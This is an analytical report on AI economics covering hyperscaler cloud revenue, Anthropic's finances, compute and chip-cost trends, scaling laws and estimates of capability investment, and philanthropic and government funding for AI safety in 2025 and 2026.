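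The financial system has coped so far. Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November, and prices then partly recovered without serious damage elsewhere. But a fall in share prices is weak evidence about how lenders would cope with a wave of defaults.

Neoclouds are the most exposed because they have no advertising or software business to absorb losses. Gartner expects more than 80% of them to lose their independence by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Gartner Sees at Least $4.9 Trillion Gap in AI Revenue* (2026).

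### How fast revenue is growing

The best evidence against a collapse is the growth of cloud revenue. 王 reports that in the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose 39% at Amazon Web Services, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud.

| Cloud business | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Increase on a year earlier (calculated from the growth rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | $46.0 billion | $12.9 billion |
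| Azure | $33.2 billion | $10.8 billion |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | $15.6 billion |
| Total | $109.9 billion | $39.2 billion |

The increase of $39 billion a quarter comes to $157 billion a year, about half of Goldman's break-even figure. Another increase of the same size would bring the three companies' added annual revenue above $300 billion by late 2027. This comparison favors the companies, because some of the growth is ordinary cloud computing, some comes from selling Google's chips, and some has to pay for equipment bought before 2026. Goldman's strategists still put current AI revenue below break-even.

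The cloud businesses are also profitable. Amazon Web Services kept 39% of its revenue as operating profit, and Google Cloud kept 36%. In Goldman's model, a 15% return requires about 35%. However, much of the equipment these companies have bought is not yet running, and their margins will come under pressure when it enters service and they start to depreciate it.

Goldman's model requires $11.6 billion of revenue a year per gigawatt, while Morgan Stanley assumes that renting out AI chips brings in $22.9 billion. Rental prices could therefore fall by almost half before returns dropped below 15%. But Goldman considers current prices well above the long-run level it assumes, according to 金融界's *高盛测算AI算力豪赌* (2026). Today's prices reflect a shortage that the new data centers should end.

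By the end of June 2026, customers had signed contracts worth about $1.69 trillion with Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, 152% more than a year earlier. Goldman calculates that the three companies need about $1 trillion of revenue from 2028 to 2030, or 59% of this backlog, to earn 15% on their 2026 and 2027 purchases. The proportion is 40% for Microsoft, 68% for Amazon and 78% for Alphabet. Microsoft's backlog had reached $677 billion by September.

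The backlog will become revenue only if customers can pay. Goldman cautions that it includes some business other than cloud computing, and that a few AI developers account for a significant part of it. Those developers rely on money from investors as well as customers, so an investor panic could hurt the backlog and the credit market at the same time.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). By November, its revenue was running at $81 billion a year (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). OpenAI's revenue figure of $13.07 billion is for 2025, which is too old to compare with Anthropic's November figure.

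Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and the company has warned investors that growth may slow sharply. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of the revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use. Revenue could therefore fall quickly if those customers used less.

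Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. It attributes the loss mainly to the high price of compute bought on short contracts. The loss also includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations to charity. Without these charges, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

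Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is 11 times its annual revenue at the November rate. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It then raised a record $81.3 billion in its stock market listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together these would cover about a quarter of the commitments, and the rest would have to come from revenue or new investors.

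### What a sharp fall could do to capability and safety work

AI spending could slump even if the technology kept improving, for example if lenders demanded higher interest rates or one large developer failed to pay for the compute it had ordered. The effects below are inferred from company accounts and earlier booms, because none of these forecasts covers what a slump would do to AI research.

Capability work would probably slow, but by less than total spending. Much of AI spending goes to phones, consulting and ordinary software, and a company can stop buying new chips while continuing to train models on those it has. Developers that need new funding for each larger model would be hurt most.

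Research takes up most of Anthropic's compute, and it is the easiest part to cut, since a developer short of cash would try to keep the part that brings in revenue. But a developer that had lost customers and still had to pay for compute under long contracts might use the spare capacity for research.

A crash would not reliably slow AI down, partly because cheaper compute would offset some of the cuts. Bandwidth prices fell to about an eighth of their earlier level after the telecoms crash. If the price of compute fell by three-quarters, a developer that halved its research budget could run twice as many experiments as before. Companies with plenty of cash, such as Microsoft, could also buy equipment from bankrupt neoclouds and move ahead of their rivals.

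Companies fund their internal safety work from the same budgets. Most of it does not directly bring in revenue, so managers under pressure might cut it more deeply than product research. They would be less likely to cut the tests they need to release a model or satisfy large customers. Research into problems that models do not yet have looks the most vulnerable, because a company can postpone it without losing sales.

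**Philanthropy** could fall even faster where it depends on shares in AI companies. Anthropic's $2 billion charge for matching donations shows the sums are already large, although employees may give to any cause, not only AI safety. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in November. They rose above $111 on the first day of trading, then fell back to about $97, according to Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026).

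Suppose a donor has promised a foundation 10 million of these shares. The gift is worth $1.1 billion at $111 a share and $830 million at the offer price of $83. If the shares fell 75% below the offer price, it would be worth about $208 million. The researchers the foundation supports would still need their full salaries. Gifts already converted to cash or government bonds would keep their value.

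Company safety budgets and share-based gifts would probably shrink at the same time, because both depend on the success of the same companies. Independent safety researchers would lose grants just as compute became cheap enough for larger experiments and laid-off engineers became easier to hire. A foundation could prepare by selling donated shares soon after receiving them and keeping enough money for several years of grants in safer assets. If AI shares kept rising, it would have less to give than if it had kept the shares.

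## How much capability the money buys

Companies will spend roughly $95 billion to $150 billion in 2026 on making AI models more capable. This spending is only 3.5% to 5.5% of what Gartner counts as AI spending, but it is growing much faster than the total. The resulting gains in capability are harder to measure, because developers improve their methods and data while adding compute. On recent trends, doubling the compute used to train a model improves its capability by about as much as three to five months of progress.

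### From dollars to chips

Servers account for about 60% of the total cost of owning a large AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Some of the money companies spend buys nothing they can use that year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites data center leases and power contracts for future capacity as examples.

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents. It rates each chip by how many 8-bit calculations it can do per second compared with an H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Google's TPU v7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

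In these units, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling roughly every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock of AI compute, which includes chips sold in earlier quarters, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

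Compute grows because companies spend more on chips and because each dollar buys more performance. Epoch AI's quarterly data on 24 chips can be used to separate these effects. In 2025 dollars, buyers spent about $120 billion on these chips in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, an increase of 63%. The average dollar bought 91% more performance in 2025 than in 2024. Together, these increases meant that buyers bought about 3.1 times as much new compute in 2025, and better chips contributed more than higher spending.

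That was an unusually good year. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then jumped when Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. Growth averaged 49% a year after inflation from 2023 to 2025. These figures use the peak speeds on specification sheets, and they overstate performance per dollar for Google's and Amazon's chips because they use the prices the companies pay their manufacturers.

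### More memory and dearer memory

The performance data end in 2025, before most of the rise in memory prices. Memory already made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips by the end of that year, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Part of the increase came from putting more memory on each chip. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, more than double the H200's 141.

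Price matters more in 2026. TrendForce expects contract prices for DRAM, the working memory in servers, to rise about 270% during the year, after rising 64% in the second half of 2025. Prices would then be about six times their mid-2025 level. Meta attributed most of a $10 billion increase in its 2026 spending guidance to component costs, particularly memory.

The research firm SemiAnalysis puts memory at about 30% of hyperscaler capex in 2026, up from 8% in 2023 and 2024, as Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026) reports. These shares allow a rough estimate of how much of the spending is inflation:

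1. In 2024, $100 of capex bought $8 of memory and $92 of everything else.
2. At a 30% share, the same $92 of other equipment comes with $39 of memory, so the total is $131.
3. If the amount of memory has not changed, higher prices have raised the cost of a data center by 31%. If the amount has doubled, it would have cost $16 at the old prices, and higher prices have raised the total by 22%.

TrendForce expects the largest cloud companies' capex to grow 98% in 2026. Removing these price effects leaves real growth of about 51% to 63%. With TrendForce's figure for memory, 47% of capex, real growth could be as low as 14%. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's chip data, which run to July 2026 and show new compute still growing about 2.5-fold a year.

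Renting AI chips has become more expensive too. The hourly price rose about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Expensive short contracts, which Anthropic blamed for its third-quarter loss, accounted for $5 billion of its $9.9 billion compute bill, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). The company's compute has therefore grown more slowly than its bill.

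The extra memory helps chips run AI agents, a benefit that H100-equivalents leave out. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, often using software tools. While the model writes, the chip has to keep reading its weights from memory, and this often limits speed more than calculation does. Epoch AI reports in *Data Insights* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply.

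### Who uses the compute

Frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI compute. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, except for the Google DeepMind range, which comes from Epoch AI's later work on who uses AI chips.

| User | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 |
| Anthropic | 1 or more |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 to 2.5 |
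| Meta Superintelligence Labs | roughly half of Meta's 2.3 |
| All AI chips in operation worldwide | 12 to 16 |

OpenAI's figure is the most reliable because the company has disclosed how much power its data centers draw. Google and Meta do not publish how they divide their chips between frontier models and other uses. Much of the remaining compute probably runs smaller developers' models, systems that choose posts and advertisements, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

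Developers divide their compute between R&D, which includes training, and inference, which means running finished models. Epoch AI collected figures for Anthropic and for two Chinese developers that published their accounts when they went public.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
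| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Anthropic's 2025 figures come from press reports of its projections. Serving customers accounted for less than a third of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, so rapid sales growth has not displaced research.

R&D compute covers much more than the final training run that produces a released model. Researchers first run many smaller experiments to choose the data, design and training method, and they train some models that the company never releases. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on R&D, and that only a minority of the R&D spending went to final training runs of released models. There are no comparable estimates for 2026.

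R&D and inference are also becoming harder to separate, since researchers now use AI agents to write and run their experiments. Running these agents is inference, but its purpose is to build better models. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

### What a training run costs

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The largest run for which it gives an estimate is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. The cost can be estimated roughly:

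1. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations per second in the 16-bit format common in training, and a large run typically achieves about 40% of that. Grok 4 would have needed about 350 million H100-hours.
2. OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That works out at about $2 per H100-hour.
3. At that price, the run would cost about $0.7 billion.

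This estimate could easily be off by half in either direction, but it helps explain why final training runs are a small part of R&D budgets. OpenAI's entire computing capacity at the end of 2025 could have done the same amount of computation in about nine days.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The fivefold growth in compute, combined with the improvement in chips, suggests growth closer to 3.5-fold a year. If costs kept growing at these rates after Grok 4, the largest runs of late 2026 would cost about $2.4 billion to $4 billion each.

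AI supercomputers are growing at a similar pace. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) studied 500 systems built since 2019 and found that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months, while their hardware cost doubled every year. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### Estimating capability investment

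The estimate below is for 2026, in billions of dollars. None of the sources makes this calculation, and several of the inputs are assumptions.

| Component | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's R&D compute | 30 | 35 | 60% to 70% of the $50 billion it planned to spend on compute |
| Anthropic's R&D compute | 17 | 20 | 60% to 70% of about $29 billion, if the fourth quarter matches the third |
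| R&D compute at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | 28 | 55 | 60% to 100% of the two rows above |
| Researchers' pay, data and other costs | 15 | 28 | 20% to 25% of the R&D compute above |
| Smaller developers, including those in China | 5 | 15 | Assumption |
| Total | 95 | 153 | |

The third row is the least certain. At the end of 2025, those three developers together had at least as much compute as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but OpenAI and Anthropic have probably grown faster since. xAI has also rented one of its largest data centers to Anthropic.

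The world's supply of compute provides a partial check. If it grew 2.6-fold during 2026 from 16 million H100-equivalents, it averaged about 27 million over the year, worth about $470 billion at $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent. If the five developers used 40% of it and devoted 65% of their share to R&D, their R&D compute would be worth about $120 billion, slightly above the $75 billion to $110 billion in the first three rows.

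The total is about 3.5% to 5.5% of Gartner's $2.75 trillion for 2026, and about 10% to 15% of Goldman Sachs' $1 trillion of AI investment. The second comparison is inexact because developers mostly rent their compute, so their rent pays for equipment over several years. The estimate includes safety research, which the same budgets cover. It leaves out chip companies' R&D, which also makes AI more capable, but less directly.

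Capability investment is growing much faster than total AI spending. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, while Gartner expects the total to grow by less than 50% in 2027.

AI developers cannot keep quadrupling their compute each year for long without much larger investment in chips. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two developers together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. They have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total. To keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capex every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

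### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to the resources used to train it. The error, called the loss, measures how badly the model predicts the next token in text it has not seen.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss L fell smoothly as compute C increased:

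L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, which leaves about 89% of it. A hundred times the compute leaves about 79%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

In this formula the loss can fall all the way to zero, so all of it is reducible. Real text is never perfectly predictable, however. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

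L(N, D) = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, or weights, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E is the error that no model can remove, which the 2022 paper estimated at 1.69. Training takes about 6 × N × D calculations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. The 2020 paper favored putting most extra compute into larger models, but the 2022 paper found that model size and data should grow about equally. To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which was four times as large and had used about the same compute but far less data.

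If a developer chooses N and D optimally, the reducible part of the loss falls as compute to the power of about −0.15. Ten times the compute therefore cuts that part by about 30%, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute. The two papers disagree less than their exponents suggest, because the exponents apply to different quantities. The 2022 formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.94, of which 0.25 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the total to about 1.86, a fall of 4%.

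### Why ability rises faster than error falls

Small reductions in error matter more on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time, assuming errors are independent and one error ruins the task. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

This effect is too small to explain recent progress by itself. If ten times the compute cut errors per step by 11%, as in the 2020 formula, the model could handle tasks only about 12% longer at the same success rate. The length of tasks that models can complete has grown much faster than that.

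METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, timed skilled people on software tasks and then tested which ones AI models could do. Its main measure is the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In February 2026, METR estimated it at about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 6 to 98 hours because METR had too few tasks hard enough to measure such a model. Even the low end of that range implies that progress had sped up.

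Task length that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year. Over the same period, training compute grew about fivefold a year, so each tenfold increase in compute went with tasks about 5.5 times as long. The difference between 5.5-fold and 12% is too large for next-token error alone to explain.

Part of the explanation is that the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict. A model can improve greatly at the few tokens that require reasoning while the average barely moves. Developers also improve models in two ways that the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 don't cover, by training them further with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and by letting them work longer on each question.

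**Algorithmic progress** is the other large factor. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This is like getting 2.8 times as much compute each year at no extra cost. Multiplied by fivefold annual growth in actual compute, it gives about 14-fold growth a year in "effective compute", the amount a developer would have needed to get the same result with the old methods.

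Better methods and cheaper chips also lower the price of running models. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Each level of capability therefore becomes cheaper to use after a developer first reaches it, even though the cost of reaching the next level keeps rising.

### Whether returns are diminishing

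Critics of heavy spending can point to the scaling laws, in which each further cut in error takes more compute than the last. Limited data could make this worse. If developers had only the 1.4 trillion tokens used for Chinchilla, the 2022 formula implies that even an arbitrarily large model could not get its loss below about 1.85, barely lower than the 1.86 it predicts for a single tenfold increase in compute with enough data.

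Results from 2026 count against the claim that progress is stalling. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into a single scale. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. Under that trend, the best scores had risen about 15 points a year since early 2024, up from about 8 points a year before then.

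But steady progress on such an index can still mean diminishing returns per dollar. If the best score rises by a similar number of points each year while a developer's compute spending triples, each extra point costs about three times as much as it did a year earlier. By METR's measure, however, returns have been roughly constant or rising. Task length grew 3.3-fold a year on the long-run trend, about as fast as compute spending at the largest developers, and appears to have grown faster since.

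Neither scale has a natural unit, so the data can't settle which is right. The answer depends on what an extra point, or an extra hour of task length, is worth. If a company's typical task takes ten hours, it might gain little from a model that works for six hours before failing and a great deal from one that works for sixteen.

### Separating money from methods

The estimates so far come from a period when developers increased compute, improved their methods and gathered better data all at once, so they do not show what extra money alone would have achieved. If compute grows fivefold and methods improve 2.8-fold every year, a model in which compute accounts for nearly all the progress fits the data about as well as one in which methods account for half.

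The two causes, more compute and better algorithms, also depend on each other. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested many of the innovations behind the algorithmic gains of 2012 to 2023 in small experiments and could reproduce only a small part of the total. Most of the gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. A developer with a small budget would have gained much less from the same change. Developers also use extra compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods, so some algorithmic progress is an indirect result of spending.

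Epoch AI's index rose faster after early 2024, which suggests that methods matter a great deal. The change coincided with the spread of reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the long-run growth of training compute shows no matching jump. The evidence is weak, though, because little is known about the compute used for closed models since early 2025.

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. In the first half of 2025, the Chinese developer Z.ai used R&D compute at about a tenth of Anthropic's yearly rate. Yet in October 2026, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. This suggests a large advantage in spending buys a fairly short lead. But it is poor evidence that the leaders could have spent less, because followers can copy published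 methods and learn from the leading models' answers.

These trends still give a rough idea of what more money would do. If all progress came from compute, doubling a model's training compute would equal 5.2 months of progress, because compute that grows fivefold a year doubles in that time. If improved methods contribute as much as Ho and colleagues estimated, doubling compute would equal about 3.1 months. Both figures assume that the developer can get the chips and enough useful data, and that the extra compute does not also speed up its research.

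## Grants and public budgets for AI safety

Foundations and other donors outside the AI companies expect to commit about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, up from about $570 million in 2025. The 2026 figure includes targets that funders may miss, and a more cautious estimate is about $1.4 billion. The foundation Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of either total. Government budgets for AI safety look much smaller. The UK's AI Security Institute, which studies advanced models and ways to reduce their risks, has £60 million a year (roughly $80 million).

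### Adding up the funders

The figures come mainly from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1. Manifund runs a website where donors can fund projects directly, so it is on its own list of funders. It warns that many of its numbers are best guesses based on public information.

The table gives Manifund's figures in millions of dollars. The lower 2026 figures come from a separate calculation that replaces the less certain targets with what funders have already paid, raised or announced, or with their 2025 level where nothing firmer is available.

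| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | 2026, lower figure | Basis of the lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Its own statement of commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 130 | Grants it was finalizing in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 60 | Same as 2025 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 30 | Same as 2025 |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 100 | 60 | Money it had raised by August |
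| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 64 | Its published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 45 | Its own estimate for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 25 | Estimate in Manifund's grants database |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 10 | Same as 2025 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | 9 | Grants up to November 1 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not listed | 10 | 0 | No published grant totals |
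| Manifund | 6 | 8 | 7 | Donations up to November 1 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | 2 | Payouts so far |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | 1,442 | |

Several of the larger targets are imprecise or uncertain. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give "up to $100m" across all its interests, which include animal welfare and democracy. Astralis, which pools money from donors in several countries, planned to "mobilize" about $100 million in 2026 but set its goal of $100 million in grants for 2027, so some of the 2026 figure is probably money raised but not yet given. Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors, has taken down the hiring page that contained its $200 million target. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund left it off its list after finding that the money had apparently not materialized.

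The 2025 column is incomplete too, which exaggerates the growth. It includes none of the more than $30 million that Astralis raised and spent in its first 18 months.

Funders also give to one another, so the table counts some money twice. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organization that also makes small grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund by November. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August and is passing on up to $2.8 million, mostly through Lightcone Commons, but Manifund counts this money under the Long-Term Future Fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Even if every BlueDot grant came from Coefficient's money, these three overlaps would add up to about $17 million, less than 1% of the 2026 total.

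A count of the money research groups receive would overlap almost completely with the table. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the nonprofit's backers in 2025. The table's rows for those funders should already include most or all of their grants to FAR.AI.

Manifund leaves out some contributions. The largest is from Nvidia, which has promised computing time it values at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Donated computing time is hard to compare with cash because the giver sets the price.

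### Whether Coefficient's billion is real

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gives to about a dozen causes. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it reports committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

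Coefficient's own account therefore supports the billion-dollar figure for 2026, but its 2025 figure is $58 million below Manifund's. Manifund added together $324 million from Coefficient's fund for work on advanced AI and $85 million from its fund for global catastrophic risks more generally. Some of the second fund's grants may have little to do with AI. The description of Coefficient's figure does not mention AI policy, which the foundation also supports, so the figure may leave out those grants.

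Much of the $1 billion will pay for work in later years. Coefficient recently approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. The two grants add about $138 million to commitments, but the recipients will spend only about $58 million a year. Payments to safety groups in 2026 are therefore probably well below $1 billion, and payments in 2027 and 2028 will be higher than new commitments alone would suggest.

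Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* attributes about half of that to a $1 billion allocation for global health charities. With more than $1 billion for AI and more than $150 million for biosecurity, the total already exceeds $2 billion, before counting farm animal welfare and the foundation's other causes. These figures, too, are consistent only if some count commitments and others count payments.

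Outsiders cannot yet check the $1 billion figure against individual grants. Coefficient's public database listed only about $287 million for the two funds in 2026 when Manifund checked it in the autumn. The database omits the foundation's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organization called Resolution.

### What the OpenAI Foundation counts as safety

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, gave about $41 million in 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that it announced $40.5 million in grants that December for community groups working on AI literacy, civic life and economic opportunity. That explains why Manifund records nothing from it for AI safety that year.

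Manifund's $250 million figure for 2026 is an estimate. The firmest public figure is from Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI cofounder who runs the foundation's "AI resilience" program. In June, he announced in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the program was finalizing more than $130 million in grants. The program covers four areas: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, making AI models safe, and studying AI's effects on young people. Only model safety clearly meets a narrow definition of AI safety. If the four areas received equal shares, which is purely an assumption, model safety would receive about $33 million of the $130 million.

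The two largest entries are hard to compare because the funders classify biosecurity differently. The OpenAI Foundation would count an air-cleaning system that slows a pandemic toward its AI program, but Coefficient records such work separately. Including Coefficient's biosecurity grants would raise the 2026 total to at least $2 billion.

The OpenAI Foundation approved $1 billion in grants across all its programs over eight months and has paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). These sums include disease research, so adding them to the safety total would overstate it. As of November 1, the foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants.

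### Government money

DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, plans to give the AI Security Institute £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, after £66 million in 2025/26. The annual budget won't rise with inflation, so the institute will be able to buy less each year while private funders expand rapidly. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that government safety institutes have also struggled to keep staff.

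The institute leads the Alignment Project, a £27 million research fund. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives OpenAI's share as £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund. The Alignment Project's list of other backers includes Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and public bodies in Canada and Australia. Adding the full £27 million to the philanthropic total and the institute's budget would count some contributions twice. The fund supported more than 60 projects in its first round, with grants of up to £1 million.

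In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $20 million for research on safe machine learning over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. AI Forge, a newer program run by the NSF and the defense research agency DARPA, offers universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million for work on interpretability, control and related topics. Canada promised C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year, for a safety institute in its 2024 federal budget. The European Union, Japan, Singapore and China also support safety work, so the British, American and Canadian sums are a minimum for government spending worldwide.

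General AI budgets are far larger than safety budgets and easy to mistake for them. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the AI Security Institute's £240 million over four years is part of a £2 billion plan to expand AI in Britain, which also pays for more computing capacity and a "Sovereign AI Unit". Counting the whole plan as safety money would overstate safety spending about eightfold. UKRI, the country's main research funder, has another £1.6 billion for AI over four years. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* gives two examples of UKRI's AI work, a system that finds faults on railways and a brain atlas for clinical trials.

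Some safety research is hidden in general budgets, because university researchers who study how to make machine learning reliable or how to see what happens inside a model often don't call their work AI safety. One rough estimate from before the current boom in grants discounted this academic work heavily for relevance and still valued it at about as much as the philanthropic funding of the time, but the result depends almost entirely on the size of the discount.

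### How fast the total has grown

Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, begun in 2023 and updated in January 2025, estimated AI safety funding at $111.2 million for 2024. Open Philanthropy supplied $63.6 million of it, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $13.2 million. Manifund's figures for 2025 are about five times McAleese's total, but the two counts use different definitions, so the difference may not reflect growth.

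Much of that difference comes from counting methods rather than growth. McAleese counted only research aimed at the risks of advanced AI and relied on public grant records. Coefficient uses a broader definition, and its own figure for 2024 is $168 million, more than two and a half times what McAleese attributed to it. Using Coefficient's figures in both counts gives about $216 million for 2024 and $508 million for 2025, a roughly 2.4-fold increase. This comparison is still approximate, because Manifund leaves out some government and company grants that McAleese included and adds other funders.

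Coefficient's own series is the most consistent. By that series, its safety funding roughly doubled in 2025 and will nearly triple in 2026 if the foundation reaches $1 billion, a sixfold increase in two years. Capital expenditure at the four largest hyperscalers roughly tripled over the same two years. From 2025 to 2026, all outside safety funding grew about 2.5-fold by the lower count and 3.3-fold by Manifund's, while AI spending grew by a little over half by Gartner's measure.

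Safety funding, however, is growing from a very small base. It will rise by roughly $0.9 billion to $1.3 billion in 2026, while Gartner's total rises by about $1 trillion. A single grant can therefore change total safety funding substantially. The $160 million for Resolution is larger than McAleese's entire count for 2024.

Forecasts of safety funding have been too high, while forecasts of AI spending have been too low. A reader of McAleese's overview projected $189 million in safety funding for 2024, including $30 million from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had received a very large cryptocurrency donation. McAleese later estimated that the institute gave $5 million. A funder's large endowment is weak evidence of how much it will give researchers in a given year.

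### Dependence on a few donors

Coefficient supplied 72% of the 2025 total. Its share would fall to 54% in 2026 if the other funders meet their targets, but only to 69% by the lower count.

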